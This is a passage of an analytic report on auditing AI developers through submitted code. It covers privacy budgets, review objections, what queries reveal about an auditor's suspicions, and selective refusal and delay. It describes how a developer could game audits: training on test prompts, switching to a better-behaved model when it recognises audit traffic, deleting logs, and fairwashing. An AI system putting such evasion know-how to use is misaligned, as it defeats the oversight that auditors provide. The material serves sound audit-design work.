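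Ellis and colleagues tested how much an outsider could still learn under the tighter restrictions. They used 32 open models so they could check their estimates against the true values. Their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, even when they had a good figure for the hidden dimension. For models with billions of parameters, they needed more than 200 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), which would cost more than $200,000 at one dollar per million tokens. The restrictions seem to have made the estimates much less accurate and more expensive, without hiding the information completely.

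Reviewers should therefore look closely at queries that return raw scores for many prompts. Auditors have good reasons to want those scores. Bucknall and colleagues explain that auditors can use them to get a reliable average with fewer repeated runs, and that some standard performance measures require them. They suggest that legal agreements could address the risk of extraction. Remote execution offers another solution, because the query can use the scores on the developer's machine and return only the final average.

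The developer should also consider how valuable the secret is. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from the layer they recovered. If customers can already estimate a number through the public API, its secrecy is a weak reason to refuse an audit. An unpublished training method deserves more protection, because a competitor could copy it.

### The privacy budget as an approval rule

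Some of these checks can be automated. In *Syft 0.5* (2021), an early description of OpenMined's software, the data owner can approve requests by hand or let a policy approve them. *Towards General-purpose Infrastructure for Protecting Scientific Data Under Study* (2021) uses a privacy budget as such a policy. The owner sets the budget, and the researcher may run any analysis and download the results as long as she stays within it.

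In its simplest form, the rule is a running total. If the whole budget is B and each query i uses εᵢ of it, the server approves query number k when

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ ≤ B.

With a privacy budget of B = 1, an auditor could ask for ten simple counts at ε = 0.1, each off by about 10 on average, or four at ε = 0.25, each off by about 4. The 2021 system lets her test a plan on a simulated copy of the budget before she uses the real one. If she uses all ten counts, the server refuses an eleventh, whatever its subject.

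The rule is valuable in an audit because it does not depend on the subject of the query. The developer sets B before seeing any query and, if the audit agreement fixes the figure, cannot reduce it when an awkward one arrives. *X-NegoBox* departs from this principle by adding less noise when the person asking is more trusted. An AI developer that did the same could give accurate answers to friendly auditors and noisy ones to critics.

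A privacy budget helps only with the check for personal data. Differential privacy leaves overall figures nearly intact, so it will not hide a number that describes the model's architecture. Developers of TensorFlow Federated, Google's software for computing on data that stays in separate places, discussed a wider set of automatic checks with OpenMined. TensorFlow's *Notes from the SIG Federated meeting on 10/13/2022* (2022) mention a scan of the code for file operations and maximum values for ε and δ, where δ is a small allowance for cases in which the privacy guarantee fails. If a developer adds a size cap and a limit on computing time, a simple count could pass without a reviewer considering whether the question is welcome.

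The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) describes fixed rules as clear, consistent and usable without special training, but also inflexible and sometimes too strict. Human reviewers handle unusual queries better. But an AI developer's reviewers, unlike OpenSAFELY's, have a stake in the answer, which is a strong reason to approve queries by fixed rules wherever possible. A person can then review any query that fails these automatic checks, and may still approve it.

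### Sorting the objections

According to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023), OpenSAFELY's checkers approve an output, approve it subject to a change, or reject it because it is not an acceptable type for release. They must comment on each decision. An AI developer can use the same distinction between faults that the researcher can fix and faults that rule out the request. The developer also needs a category for objections that protect only its own reputation.

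| Objection | Examples | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower output would cure it | The query returns whole documents where a count would do, counts for very small groups, or raw scores where an average would do | Name the change, and approve the query once the auditor makes it |
| It justifies refusal | The code sends private data outside; the answer is itself a valuable trade secret; the work falls outside the written scope; the auditor cannot safely store hazardous results | Refuse, point to the line or rule, and explain whether a different query could answer the question |
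| It protects only reputation | The result may embarrass the company, attract press coverage or encourage a lawsuit | Approve, and publish a reply if the company thinks the result misleading |

A reviewer can identify a reputational objection by asking whether they would still raise it if the result favoured the developer. A document containing someone's home address, for example, is private whether or not the audit clears the model. If the reviewer would drop the objection if the count were zero, they are objecting to the finding.

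A false finding would harm the developer unfairly, which is a reason for the reviewer to check the auditor's method rather than refuse the query. The reviewer can ask for the auditor's error rates before the query runs, and the developer can publish its own account afterwards.

Refusals based on legal risk are harder to judge, because a company has a real interest in not producing evidence against itself, but an audit meant to find misconduct is useless if the company can refuse any query that might find some. A company that volunteers for an audit can still exclude a topic openly in the written scope, where readers of the final report can see the gap. EU platform law limits a platform's discretion by listing the grounds on which it may object to a researcher's request.

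Reviewers can also cite privacy when their real worry is reputation. To make this harder, the procedure should require reviewers to identify, for each objection, the line of code or part of the output at fault and, where possible, the change that would fix it. OpenSAFELY's checkers already explain their refusals and, where appropriate, advise researchers on how to modify the output.

### One query and three objections

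Suppose that a commercial developer holds the training set in EleutherAI's search for biological agents. In her first version of the query, the auditor searches for three agents and asks for the number of matching documents, along with the full text of each match. The reviewer replies:

> Please change the output. The function returns whole documents, which may contain personal details or dangerous instructions. We will approve a version that returns one count for each agent.

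The auditor can answer this objection by narrowing the output. If the search finds 60 documents of about 5,000 characters each, the text takes up 300 kilobytes, 30 times a 10-kilobyte limit. Three counts, each between zero and 200,000, fit in 54 bits. Counts can still indicate whether the material is present, but the auditor cannot check them for false alarms. She can reasonably ask for something in return, such as a signed statement from the developer of how many matches were genuine.

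She then tries to improve the search. EleutherAI suggests that searching by meaning could reduce the errors of a keyword search, so she writes a version that sends each document to an outside service for comparison. It still returns only three counts. The reviewer replies:

> We refused this query because line 14 sends the text of every document to a server outside our control. This would release the dataset, whatever the function returns. If you rewrite the query to use a search model on our machine, we will install one for you.

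This refusal is justified even if the auditor meant no harm. The output is already narrow, and narrowing it further would not stop the documents from leaving. Anyone with access to the code can verify the reason by checking whether line 14 contacts an outside server. The auditor can still get her answer with a different program.

In her third version, the search model runs on the developer's machine. The query returns three counts, stays within the written scope and costs little to run. The reviewer replies:

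> Refused. Without context, a count above zero could give the impression that our model helps people to make biological weapons.

A reviewer would not raise this objection to a count of zero. The concern about context may be sincere, since a training set can contain documents about influenza just because it includes medical textbooks. But the developer can explain that in a statement published with the result. If the reviewer had instead raised the security concern that attackers could use a published count to choose which model to try, the developer could ask the auditor to report the count only to a government body. Neither concern justifies withholding the count from the auditor.

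## What the code tells the developer about the auditor's suspicions

A developer that reviews code learns something about the auditor's suspicions from every query, including those that never run. When the reviewer refused the third version of the biological-agents query, they had already learned from the drafts which agents worried the auditor and how she searched for them.

### Reading a single query

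Suppose an auditor suspects that a company's chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines more often in Spanish than in English, and that the trouble started with an update in March. The company's log gives each reply a danger score between 0 and 1. She submits this function:

```python
def query(log):
    log = log[log.date >= "2026-03-01"]
    log = log[log.prompt.str.contains("insulin|warfarin")]
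    dangerous = log.danger_score > 0.8
    rate = dangerous.groupby(log.language).mean()
    return rate["es"] - rate["en"]
```

| Part of the query | What the reviewer can infer |
|---|---|
| Data: replies since 1 March | She thinks something changed around that date |
| Search terms: insulin and warfarin, a blood thinner | She is worried about drugs for which a wrong dose can kill |
| Metric: the danger score | She is counting harmful replies and will overlook unhelpful ones |
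| Threshold: above 0.8 | A reply that scores 0.79 is safe from this audit |
| Comparison group: Spanish against English | She suspects unequal treatment, and is not looking at other languages |

The reviewer can combine these inferences with facts the auditor doesn't have. The developer knows what it released on 1 March, and its complaints file may record that a Spanish-speaking customer took the wrong dose of insulin. From a few lines of code, the reviewer might be able to identify the case that prompted the audit, and perhaps the person who told the auditor about it.

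Such guesses can also be wrong. The auditor may have picked 1 March because the quarter's data started there, or chosen the two drugs from a textbook. But sometimes the developer doesn't have to guess. Dailymotion, for example, received the researchers' topic and method along with their code.

The auditor could reveal less about her suspicions by requesting more figures than she needs. If her function returned the rate of dangerous replies for every combination of 12 months, 10 languages and 50 drugs, she could pick out the figures she wanted on her own computer, and the developer could not tell from the code which ones they were. But the 6,000 figures, at 16 bits each, would take up 12 kilobytes, which is over the 10-kilobyte limit in the earlier example, and many of them would describe only a handful of users. A careful reviewer would ask her to narrow the output, which would protect users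 but tend to expose her suspicions, because she would have to specify in the code what she is looking for.

### What a follow-up adds

Even if the hardware hides a query's result from the developer, the developer may be able to guess it from the auditor's later queries. Suppose the developer approves the query, and a week later the auditor submits the same function without warfarin and with the rates broken down by week. The developer can now guess that the first result was high, that the auditor suspects insulin in particular, and that she wants to find out when the problem began. If she had moved to an unrelated subject, the developer could have guessed that the first result was unremarkable.

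A developer that saw the first result learns from the auditor's follow-up code how she interpreted it. If she follows up a difference of two percentage points, she evidently considers a difference of that size worth pursuing, and the developer can use this to judge how she will treat the next result.

This leak occurs only when the auditor chooses her queries based on earlier answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) calls such audits active, and notes that most published black-box audits of web platforms are not. If the auditor fixes her list of queries in advance, her next query reveals nothing about the earlier answers. But if she sends the list all at once, the developer can study the whole audit before answering any of it. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that this makes manipulation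 easier, and that the auditor can no longer use one answer to choose the next question.

Remote execution partly solves this problem, because a query is a program and can contain its own follow-up. For example, the auditor could write a function that also computes the weekly rates if the difference between Spanish and English exceeds 0.02. The developer can read that rule in the code, but if it can see neither the output nor the running time, it does not learn whether the condition was met. However, the auditor has to think of her follow-ups in advance, and she is least likely to have planned for the surprises in a dataset she has never seen.

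### Hiding the real question among decoys

An auditor can also send *decoys*, which are queries on subjects that she does not particularly suspect. To measure how much they help, assume that the developer initially considers eight suspicions equally likely. Singling out one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, since each bit halves the number of possibilities. A query that names one suspicion discloses all 3 bits.

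Now the auditor sends the real query along with three equally plausible decoys. The developer can rule out the four subjects that she left out, but cannot choose among the four that remain. Its uncertainty has fallen from 3 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so she has disclosed

3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Withholding those 2 bits requires the auditor to use four times the computing and the developer to do four times the review. In the AI Safety Institute's pilot with Anthropic, one evaluation took 28 minutes to agree on and run. At that pace, four would take nearly two hours of joint calls. To disclose nothing, the auditor would have to send all eight queries.

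Decoys also use up a privacy budget. If the auditor splits a budget of 1 equally among the count she wants and three decoy counts of the same people, each count is off by about 4 instead of 1.

If the auditor follows up only on her real query, the developer learns the remaining 2 bits from the second round, and the decoys no longer protect her. To prevent this, she also has to follow up on the decoys, with queries that look like sensible reactions to their answers. An inquiry with one initial query and two follow-ups then takes 12 queries instead of 3.

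The calculation also depends on the decoys being equally plausible. If the developer knows that the auditor specialises in medical harm, it might give the insulin query a 70% chance of being the real one and each decoy 10%. Its remaining uncertainty is then

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.4 bits,

and the auditor has disclosed about 1.6 bits instead of 1. Auditors with broad remits can hide more easily than specialists.

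A developer may reasonably object to paying for decoy queries, whose answers the auditor doesn't need. The audit agreement should therefore state whether the auditor may send decoys and how many, without requiring her to identify them. If a decoy reveals a fault, she should be prepared to report it as she would a fault revealed by any other query.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use a cheaper kind of decoy, which hides the individual test cases and leaves the subject of the audit in the open. They consider a model that makes yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. The auditor measures the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions and passes the model if the gap is no larger than some tolerance. A developer that knows the test cases can pass by changing a few answers. The minimum number is

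(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group,

rounded up. With 400 test cases split equally between the groups, a developer that is 0.01 over the tolerance needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

In their protocol, the two sides first agree on a larger set of candidates, say 2,000. The developer records the model's decision on every candidate and commits to the records so that it can't alter them later. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for fetching entries from a database without its operator learning which ones. The developer now has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 candidates, and it takes ten changes just to bring the gap down to the tolerance. A random sample of 400 may easily show a larger gap, so a developer that wants to be confident of passing must make many more changes.

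By Godinot and colleagues' formula, 220 changes would be enough for a 95% chance of passing. The formula is cautious, so fewer might work, but in this example its guarantee holds only if the auditor tolerates a gap of at least 0.21, a very loose standard. Still, the more answers a developer falsifies, the more likely it is to falsify one that the auditor can check because she already knows the model's true answer from the public version or another source. In calculations for datasets on credit default, criminal justice and hate speech, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of catching a manipulation, but it helped very little with the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates.

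Retrieving one answer took about a millisecond from a small database and under four seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. An auditor can therefore use thousands of decoy test cases, but only a few decoy programs, because people have to read each program.

### What a forewarned developer could do

A developer that has worked out what an auditor suspects might respond in at least five ways:

| Response | What the code supplies | What would prevent or expose it |
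|---|---|---|
| Correct only the tested behaviour | Search terms, comparison group, threshold | Later tests on neighbouring subjects |
| Train the model on the prompts | Prompts written into the code | Encrypted or newly written prompts |
| Substitute a better-behaved model | Signs by which to recognise audit traffic | Attestation, or comparison with answers that ordinary users receive |
| Delete or edit logs | Dates and search terms | A fingerprint of the log that the developer hands over before it reads any query |
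| Prepare a defence | The likely accusation | Nothing, and it is often legitimate |

Meta's conduct in Japan is a well-documented example of the first response. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams, according to a Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent advertisements there. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that came up, according to Godinot and colleagues' summary of the Reuters report. Japan had been considering a requirement to verify advertisers but did not impose one, and Meta went on to write what the documents call a "global playbook", SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

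A Meta spokesperson told the press that any removals came from genuine enforcement. The deleted advertisements may all have been scams, and removing them protected whoever would have seen them. But the regulators were using their searches to sample what Japanese users saw, and once Meta had cleaned up those results, they no longer represented the rest. The regulators had typed their search terms into a public tool, so Meta had to work out which searches were theirs. An auditor who submits code gives the developer the search terms directly, along with the metric and the threshold.

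Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The emission controls worked less well outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have written such precise software without detailed knowledge of the test procedure. An AI developer would have an easier task, since it usually knows when a test is happening and keeps control of the system throughout.

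There is also evidence that test questions end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong signs of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models. That research concerned benchmarks in general, and leakage can happen by accident, for instance when a developer trains on web pages that contain the questions. Some test-makers already withhold their best questions. ARC-AGI's creators, for example, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of their abstract puzzles because they did not want to expose the fully private set to a company's servers.

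The evidence for the other responses is weaker. Meta supplied scientists with data that turned out to contain errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recount that critics of a later study of political polarisation, by Meta and independent scientists, found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during the research than before it. Both problems damaged the research, but neither proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone. Beers and Toner mention deleted logs and switched models as ways a developer might game an audit, but do not report that either has happened.

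Researchers have studied *model substitution*, in which a provider secretly answers with a different model from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses scenarios in which the provider does this to evade benchmarks as well as to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for a small, random share of requests, which is hard to detect because most answers still come from the advertised model. A developer that had read an auditor's prompts could send only those prompts to a safer model, instead of choosing at random, and leave every other user's answers unchanged. *API-TAIL* also accepts a test that wrongly flags an honest provider up to 10% of the time, so a single positive result would justify further checks but not an accusation.

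None of these cases involves an AI developer that read an auditor's code and then altered its model or data, but the mathematics shows how such a developer could cheat undetected. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor who can get answers only through a channel that the developer runs. If the developer knows the test cases and the metric, it can return answers that meet the fairness threshold, and the auditor cannot distinguish them from a fair model's answers. If a query's code includes its test cases, a developer that reads the code learns both the test cases and the metric.

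The auditor can defend herself by comparing the developer's answers with what she already knows about the task. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe this knowledge as a set of models, H, whose answers she would find believable. A developer passes the audit if its answers come from a model in both H and F, the set of fair models. At least one such model must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know that the developer was unfair before she asked anything. A developer that knows H can therefore use one of these models for the audit and appear both fair and honest, whatever it shows its users. If it doesn't know H, its altered answers may fall outside H and reveal the manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that auditors should collect their own labelled examples and keep them private.

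These proofs assume that the developer can change its answers after reading the questions. A procedure can remove that assumption without hiding the questions at all. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, have the developer publish cryptographic fingerprints of its training data and model, with a proof that training on the data produced the model. Only afterwards does the auditor send her function. The developer runs it and publishes the answer with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone confirm that the function ran correctly on the original data and model but reveals nothing else about their contents. (The method does reveal the model's architecture.)

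With this method, checking a training set of about 1,000 pictures for copyrighted images cost $108. Checking whether a film recommender was suppressing an item cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. These models were small, and proofs for a large language model would be far more expensive.

The developer in this scheme reads the auditor's entire function, so her suspicions are no more private than in ordinary code review. But the developer can no longer delete the evidence or swap the model and still produce a valid proof. Ordinary audits can copy this order of events more simply. Before the auditor submits anything, the developer hands over hashes of the log and the model's weights, and the software later checks that the query ran on files with the same hashes. This does not help if the developer had already cleaned the log, and the developer can still refuse the query,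 fix the public product before the findings appear, or brief its lawyers.

Some of that freedom is desirable. If a developer reads the insulin query and immediately corrects the chatbot's advice on insulin, patients are safer. The audit report should then say that the fault existed in March and that the developer corrected it after seeing the query, and the auditor should test a few other drugs. A developer is also entitled to prepare its reply to a serious accusation. Auditors usually give it time to do so by showing it a draft report after they have collected the evidence.

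### Public scrutiny of methods

Bucknall and colleagues conclude from risks like these that auditors need privacy as much as developers do. One of the two objections they consider is that outsiders should be able to see how auditors work, since otherwise nobody can tell a careful evaluation from a sloppy one. They find this compelling, and suggest that an official body could accredit competent evaluators, or that openness could vary with the sensitivity of the subject.

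Accreditation is evidence to the public that an auditor is generally competent, but it can't reveal a mistake in a particular query. A better answer to the objection is that the auditor can keep her code private during the audit and publish it with the results. The harm comes from the developer seeing the code before the query runs, and outsiders don't need it until they judge the finding. The auditor would then have to write new test questions for the next audit, or keep the questions sealed and publish only the program that scored them.

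A similar conflict arose in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, an American copyright case in which a group of writers claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their lawyers tested ChatGPT with a series of prompts and quoted some of the results in the complaint. OpenAI said the writers had cherry-picked those results and wanted to see the other tests too, including the ones that had not reproduced the books.

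A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over the prompts, outputs and account settings. He reasoned that OpenAI could not replicate the tests without knowing exactly which prompts and settings the lawyers had used (Washington Legal Foundation, *Uncharted Waters*, 2025). The argument for public scrutiny rests on the same reasoning.

On 8 August 2024, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him. US courts protect what lawyers prepare for litigation, known as *work product*, and protect material that contains a lawyer's opinions and strategy most strongly. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) quotes her finding that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained counsel's "mental impressions and opinions" about how to question the system. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) reports that she called such material "virtually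 undiscoverable", meaning the other side can almost never obtain it.

The protection covered the tests that had found nothing, but Bloomberg Law reports that the authors still had to disclose the prompts, outputs and settings behind the results in their complaint.

Few auditors could rely on this ruling. It covers lawyers preparing for a lawsuit, and one district judge's decision does not bind other courts. It also limits only what an opponent can demand. The authors' lawyers had typed their prompts into OpenAI's service, so the company's servers had already received them. An auditor who submits code for review likewise gives it to the developer voluntarily. She would need a clause in the audit agreement restricting who at the developer may read her queries and what they may do with them.

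The judge's compromise is still a useful model for such a clause. The auditor would publish the code behind every finding she reports and keep her other queries private. The weakness, as OpenAI complained, is that readers don't see the queries that found nothing. If an auditor runs 20 tests on a faultless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Publishing only the false alarm would mislead readers, so she should always publish the number of queries she ran. If she wants to keep the unsuccessful ones private, she can let an independent statistician inspect them.

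### Better audits through collaboration

The other objection Bucknall and colleagues discuss is that developers know their models best and could help auditors test them if they knew what the auditors were doing. Anthropic made this point in 2023 about an audit by ARC, the evaluation group now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic thought it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach, which it called "clever and well-designed".

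An auditor who keeps her suspicions secret may fail to bring out a dangerous capability and wrongly reassure people, when the developer's engineers may have known the prompt format or setting that would have revealed it. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide most of this help through deeper access and more information about the model. The auditor would remain independent, though she may waste some effort rediscovering what the company already knows.

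Their reply holds for help a developer can give without knowing the question, such as a guide to prompting the model or a version without safeguards. It doesn't fully answer Anthropic's remark, which was about advice that depended on the details of ARC's method. That remark is one company's opinion of a single audit, though, and nobody repeated the audit with Anthropic's help to see how much more ARC would have found.

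The remark also comes from a company that wanted the auditor to succeed. A developer whose policy is to look for dangerous capabilities before release may want to know about them, but it has much less reason to help an auditor show that its chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish or was trained on pirated books. Even a well-meaning engineer may suggest changes to a query that make an embarrassing result less likely.

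An audit can benefit from the developer's expertise by running in two rounds. In the first, the auditor keeps as much of her method private as the technology allows and deposits her results with someone outside the company. She then shows the developer her code, takes its advice and runs the revised version. The report gives both sets of results. If she finds more in the second round, the developer's advice was useful. If she finds less, readers can examine the changes the developer suggested and judge whether they corrected an error in the audit or concealed a fault in the model.

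## How refusal and delay distort an audit

A developer can change what an audit finds without altering its model or logs, by answering the auditor's questions slowly or answering only some of them. It may have good reasons, such as a busy reviewer or a real leak that a refusal would prevent. Whatever the reason, the auditor goes without the answer, and readers of her report may never learn that she asked the question.

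### How delay adds up

Suppose an audit requires 40 queries, and the auditor writes each one after seeing the previous answer. At 28 minutes per query, the pace of the AI Safety Institute's pilot with Anthropic, the queries take about 19 hours. If the developer needs two working days to reply to each query, they take 16 weeks.

An auditor who can write all 40 queries in advance loses much less time. Two working days are 16 working hours. If the reviewer spends 28 minutes of that time on the query, the query spends the other 15½ hours waiting. A batch of 40 waits only once. The reviewer then works through it in about 19 hours, so the auditor has every answer in a little over four working days. If each of n queries needs a review time r, and each submission first waits for a time w, the totals are

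- successive queries: n × (w + r)
- one batch: w + n × r

The reviewer does the same amount of work in both cases. The auditor who works step by step waits n times instead of once.

Auditors who cannot browse the data often have to work step by step. In the insulin example, the first query might show that the chatbot's replies are more dangerous in Spanish than in English. The auditor then wants to know which drug is responsible, when the problem began and which kinds of question bring it out, and she can't sensibly write the last of these queries before she has the earlier answers. If the audit agreement gives her 60 working days, the developer's reply time determines how many steps she can take:

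| Time to each reply | Successive queries in 60 working days |
|---|---|
| Half a day | 120 |
| Two days | 30 |
| One week | 12 |
| Two weeks | 6 |

An auditor limited to six steps may be able to report that the advice is worse in Spanish but not explain why, and the developer can then dismiss the difference as unexplained. Slow review favours audits that run a fixed list of tests, which are good at checking for known faults but bad at finding new ones.

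An auditor can reduce the number of review rounds by writing conditional follow-ups into each query, but the number of follow-ups grows quickly. If each answer can go one of two ways, planning three steps ahead takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pieces of analysis, of which the auditor will use three. At three steps per round, forty steps would take 14 rounds, or 28 working days if each round takes two days. Planning ten steps ahead would take 1,023 pieces of analysis, all of which the reviewer would have to read.

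OpenMined's profile on the UK government's website lists review at the developer's own pace as a benefit. Nobody has to join a call, and a reviewer who has time to think is less likely to miss a leak or to refuse a query out of caution. But the auditor has to wait for each review. The parties could compromise by reserving one four-hour afternoon a week for live review. At the pilot's pace, eight queries fit into an afternoon, so a chain of 40 would take five weeks instead of 16. The reviewer could still take longer over an unusual query.

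### Models that change before the audit ends

A commercial model can change a lot in 16 weeks. If the developer updates its chatbot every six weeks and each query takes two working days, the auditor puts 15 queries to the first version, 15 to the second and ten to the third. If she finds a high rate of dangerous replies with query 14 and a low rate with query 18, she can't tell whether the update fixed the problem or the two queries measured different things.

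Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers give each version of a model an arbitrary identifier, which would distinguish the versions without revealing anything about how they work. The auditor can then record the identifier with every result. She can also ask the developer to keep the original version running until her last query. That makes the results comparable, but by the time she finishes they may describe a model that nobody uses any more, so she should repeat the most important queries on the current version before she publishes.

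Facebook's algorithm changed while Meta and independent scientists were studying polarisation around the 2020 US election. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) reports that the changes may have reduced the amount of polarising content, and that the study's researchers acknowledged this could have affected their results.

### Selective refusal

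Suppose an auditor submits 20 queries, five of which would return adverse results, or ones that count against the developer. A complete audit would report that 25% of results were adverse. If the developer refuses three of those five queries, the auditor receives 17 results, two of them adverse, and the share falls to about 12%. A reader who checked all 17 results would find each one accurate.

If the report also says that the developer refused three queries, readers can work out how far the figure might be off. At best, none of the three would have been adverse, which gives 2 out of 20, or 10%. At worst, all three would have been, which gives 5 out of 20, or 25%. If the auditor submitted N queries, got a adverse results and received no answer to u queries, then

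a ÷ N ≤ true share ≤ (a + u) ÷ N.

The count of unanswered queries should include any still pending when the audit ended. Otherwise the developer could avoid a recorded refusal by letting the time run out. The range of possible results is as wide as the share of queries left unanswered, so three unanswered queries out of 20 leave an uncertainty of 15 percentage points, and ten leave 50.

The audit's standard determines whether that uncertainty matters. If the parties agreed that the developer passes with an adverse share below 30%, it passes even in the worst case. If they agreed on 5%, it fails even in the best case. If they agreed on 15%, the outcome depends on the three missing answers, and the auditor can't honestly report a pass or a fail.

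The auditor can give readers a more useful range by breaking it down by subject, which shows where the refusals leave the results uncertain. Suppose that six of the 20 queries were about medical advice, that all three refusals were among them, and that one of the three medical results she received was adverse. The adverse share for medical advice is between 17% and 67%. For the other 14 queries, none of which was refused, it is exactly one in 14, or 7%.

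Counting adverse results also treats every finding as equally serious. If five of 20 queries would produce adverse results, and the developer refuses the only one that would have exposed a danger to life, the auditor reports four out of 19. That is 21%, close to the true 25%. The report should therefore state how many queries were refused and describe what each would have tested.

None of these figures establishes that the developer chose its refusals to hide faults. Suppose an independent inspector later ran the three refused queries and found that all three were adverse. If the developer had picked three of the 20 at random, the chance of that would be

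(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.9%.

Even a reviewer who cared only about privacy and security might refuse queries about serious harm more often than other queries, because they are more likely to involve medical records or hazardous material. So the inspector would have to read the reasons for refusal as well as the results.

### Questions that auditors never submit

The published range of 10% to 25% covers only the queries that the auditor submitted. Suppose she planned 25 queries but dropped five because she expected the developer to refuse them. If four of those five would have given adverse results, along with five of the 20 she submitted, the true share is nine out of 25, or 36%, which is above the range.

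It can be sensible for an auditor to drop a query that the developer is likely to refuse. If each reply takes two days and she has 60 working days, she can submit 30 queries one after another. A query with a 20% chance of approval takes the same two days as one that is sure to be approved, so she would spend an average of ten working days for each answer she got. If she wants as many answers as possible, she will ask safer questions. The developer can reduce the time she loses to risky queries by letting her submit them while her main sequence of queries continues.

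An auditor may also worry about losing access altogether. Bucknall and colleagues point out that outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away without consequences. Evaluators therefore have very little bargaining power, and may end up with minimal access and no firm guarantee of their own privacy. (They also warn that badly designed regulation could give evaluators so much power that it endangers the model's security.) An auditor who fears losing access has reason to keep her most awkward question until the end, when she has least to lose, or not to ask it at all. Beers and Toner recommend a legal *safe harbour* to protect AI auditors from account suspensions and legal reprisals. That would remove some of the fear, but it would not oblige a developer to invite the same auditor back.

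Self-censorship by auditors is hard to measure because a question that nobody submitted leaves no record, so the argument that it happens rests on auditors' incentives.

### Meta's 2020 election research

Both of Beers and Toner's case studies, the Dailymotion audit and the enclave pilot, ended with the owner approving the code, so they offer little evidence about refusals. The research on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election offers more, because an observer followed it from the inside. It had the same basic structure as an audit of submitted code, although it was not one. Meta's researchers worked with users' raw data, which the outside academics did not receive. The academics checked code and watched analyses over a shared screen.

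Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the observer of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership. He sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta researchers and staff on the academic team. He published his assessment in *Science* as "Independence by Permission" and discussed it in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but concluded that the partnership should not be a model for future ones because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed.

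The academics had negotiated strong protection for their results. Meta paid for the research, but they took no money from the company. They had the final say over study design and interpretation. Before publication, Meta could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information. Under the original rules, Meta employees outside the research team could not learn the results until a few weeks before publication, so executives had little chance to react to an unwelcome finding during the research.

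Meta had more influence over which questions the academics could ask. It could reject a proposal on privacy or legal grounds. Some of the academics also wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta allowed only simpler changes, such as showing people posts in chronological order or having them deactivate their accounts. The first experiments found that such changes had no detectable effect on polarisation, but they did not test whether a better-designed feature would have one.

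In another case, the academics could not find out what data was available. The lead researchers on one paper wanted data on who follows whom, and understood Meta to have said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, and that another team on the project was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. An auditor whose request is refused should therefore ask for the closest alternative the developer would approve.

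Wagner also noticed that Meta was more reluctant to let researchers study the text of posts than to share totals, such as how many people had liked posts containing misinformation. He attributed this to both privacy and public relations.

A developer can influence an audit's result even when it shares the data. Heiss and Freiling observe that platforms can choose their own definition of a concept and release only the data that fits it. The auditor in the insulin example relies on a danger score in the company's log. If the company scores a reply as dangerous only when it names a specific lethal dose, her query will run without objection and return very little.

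The order of the work also mattered. Meta recommended finishing the experiments first, and the academics agreed. Meta's researchers had told Wagner that they expected the experiments to be the least likely to find large effects. When the first four papers came out in July 2023, three of them reporting experiments, some headlines suggested that Facebook might not have ruined politics after all. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, which could explain the recommendation, and Wagner did not claim to know Meta's motive. According to an update of Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), only two more of the 16 planned papers had appeared by May 2025. In a query-based audit, the auditor can guard against this distortion by setting the order herself and publishing no overall conclusion until the slow queries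 are finished.

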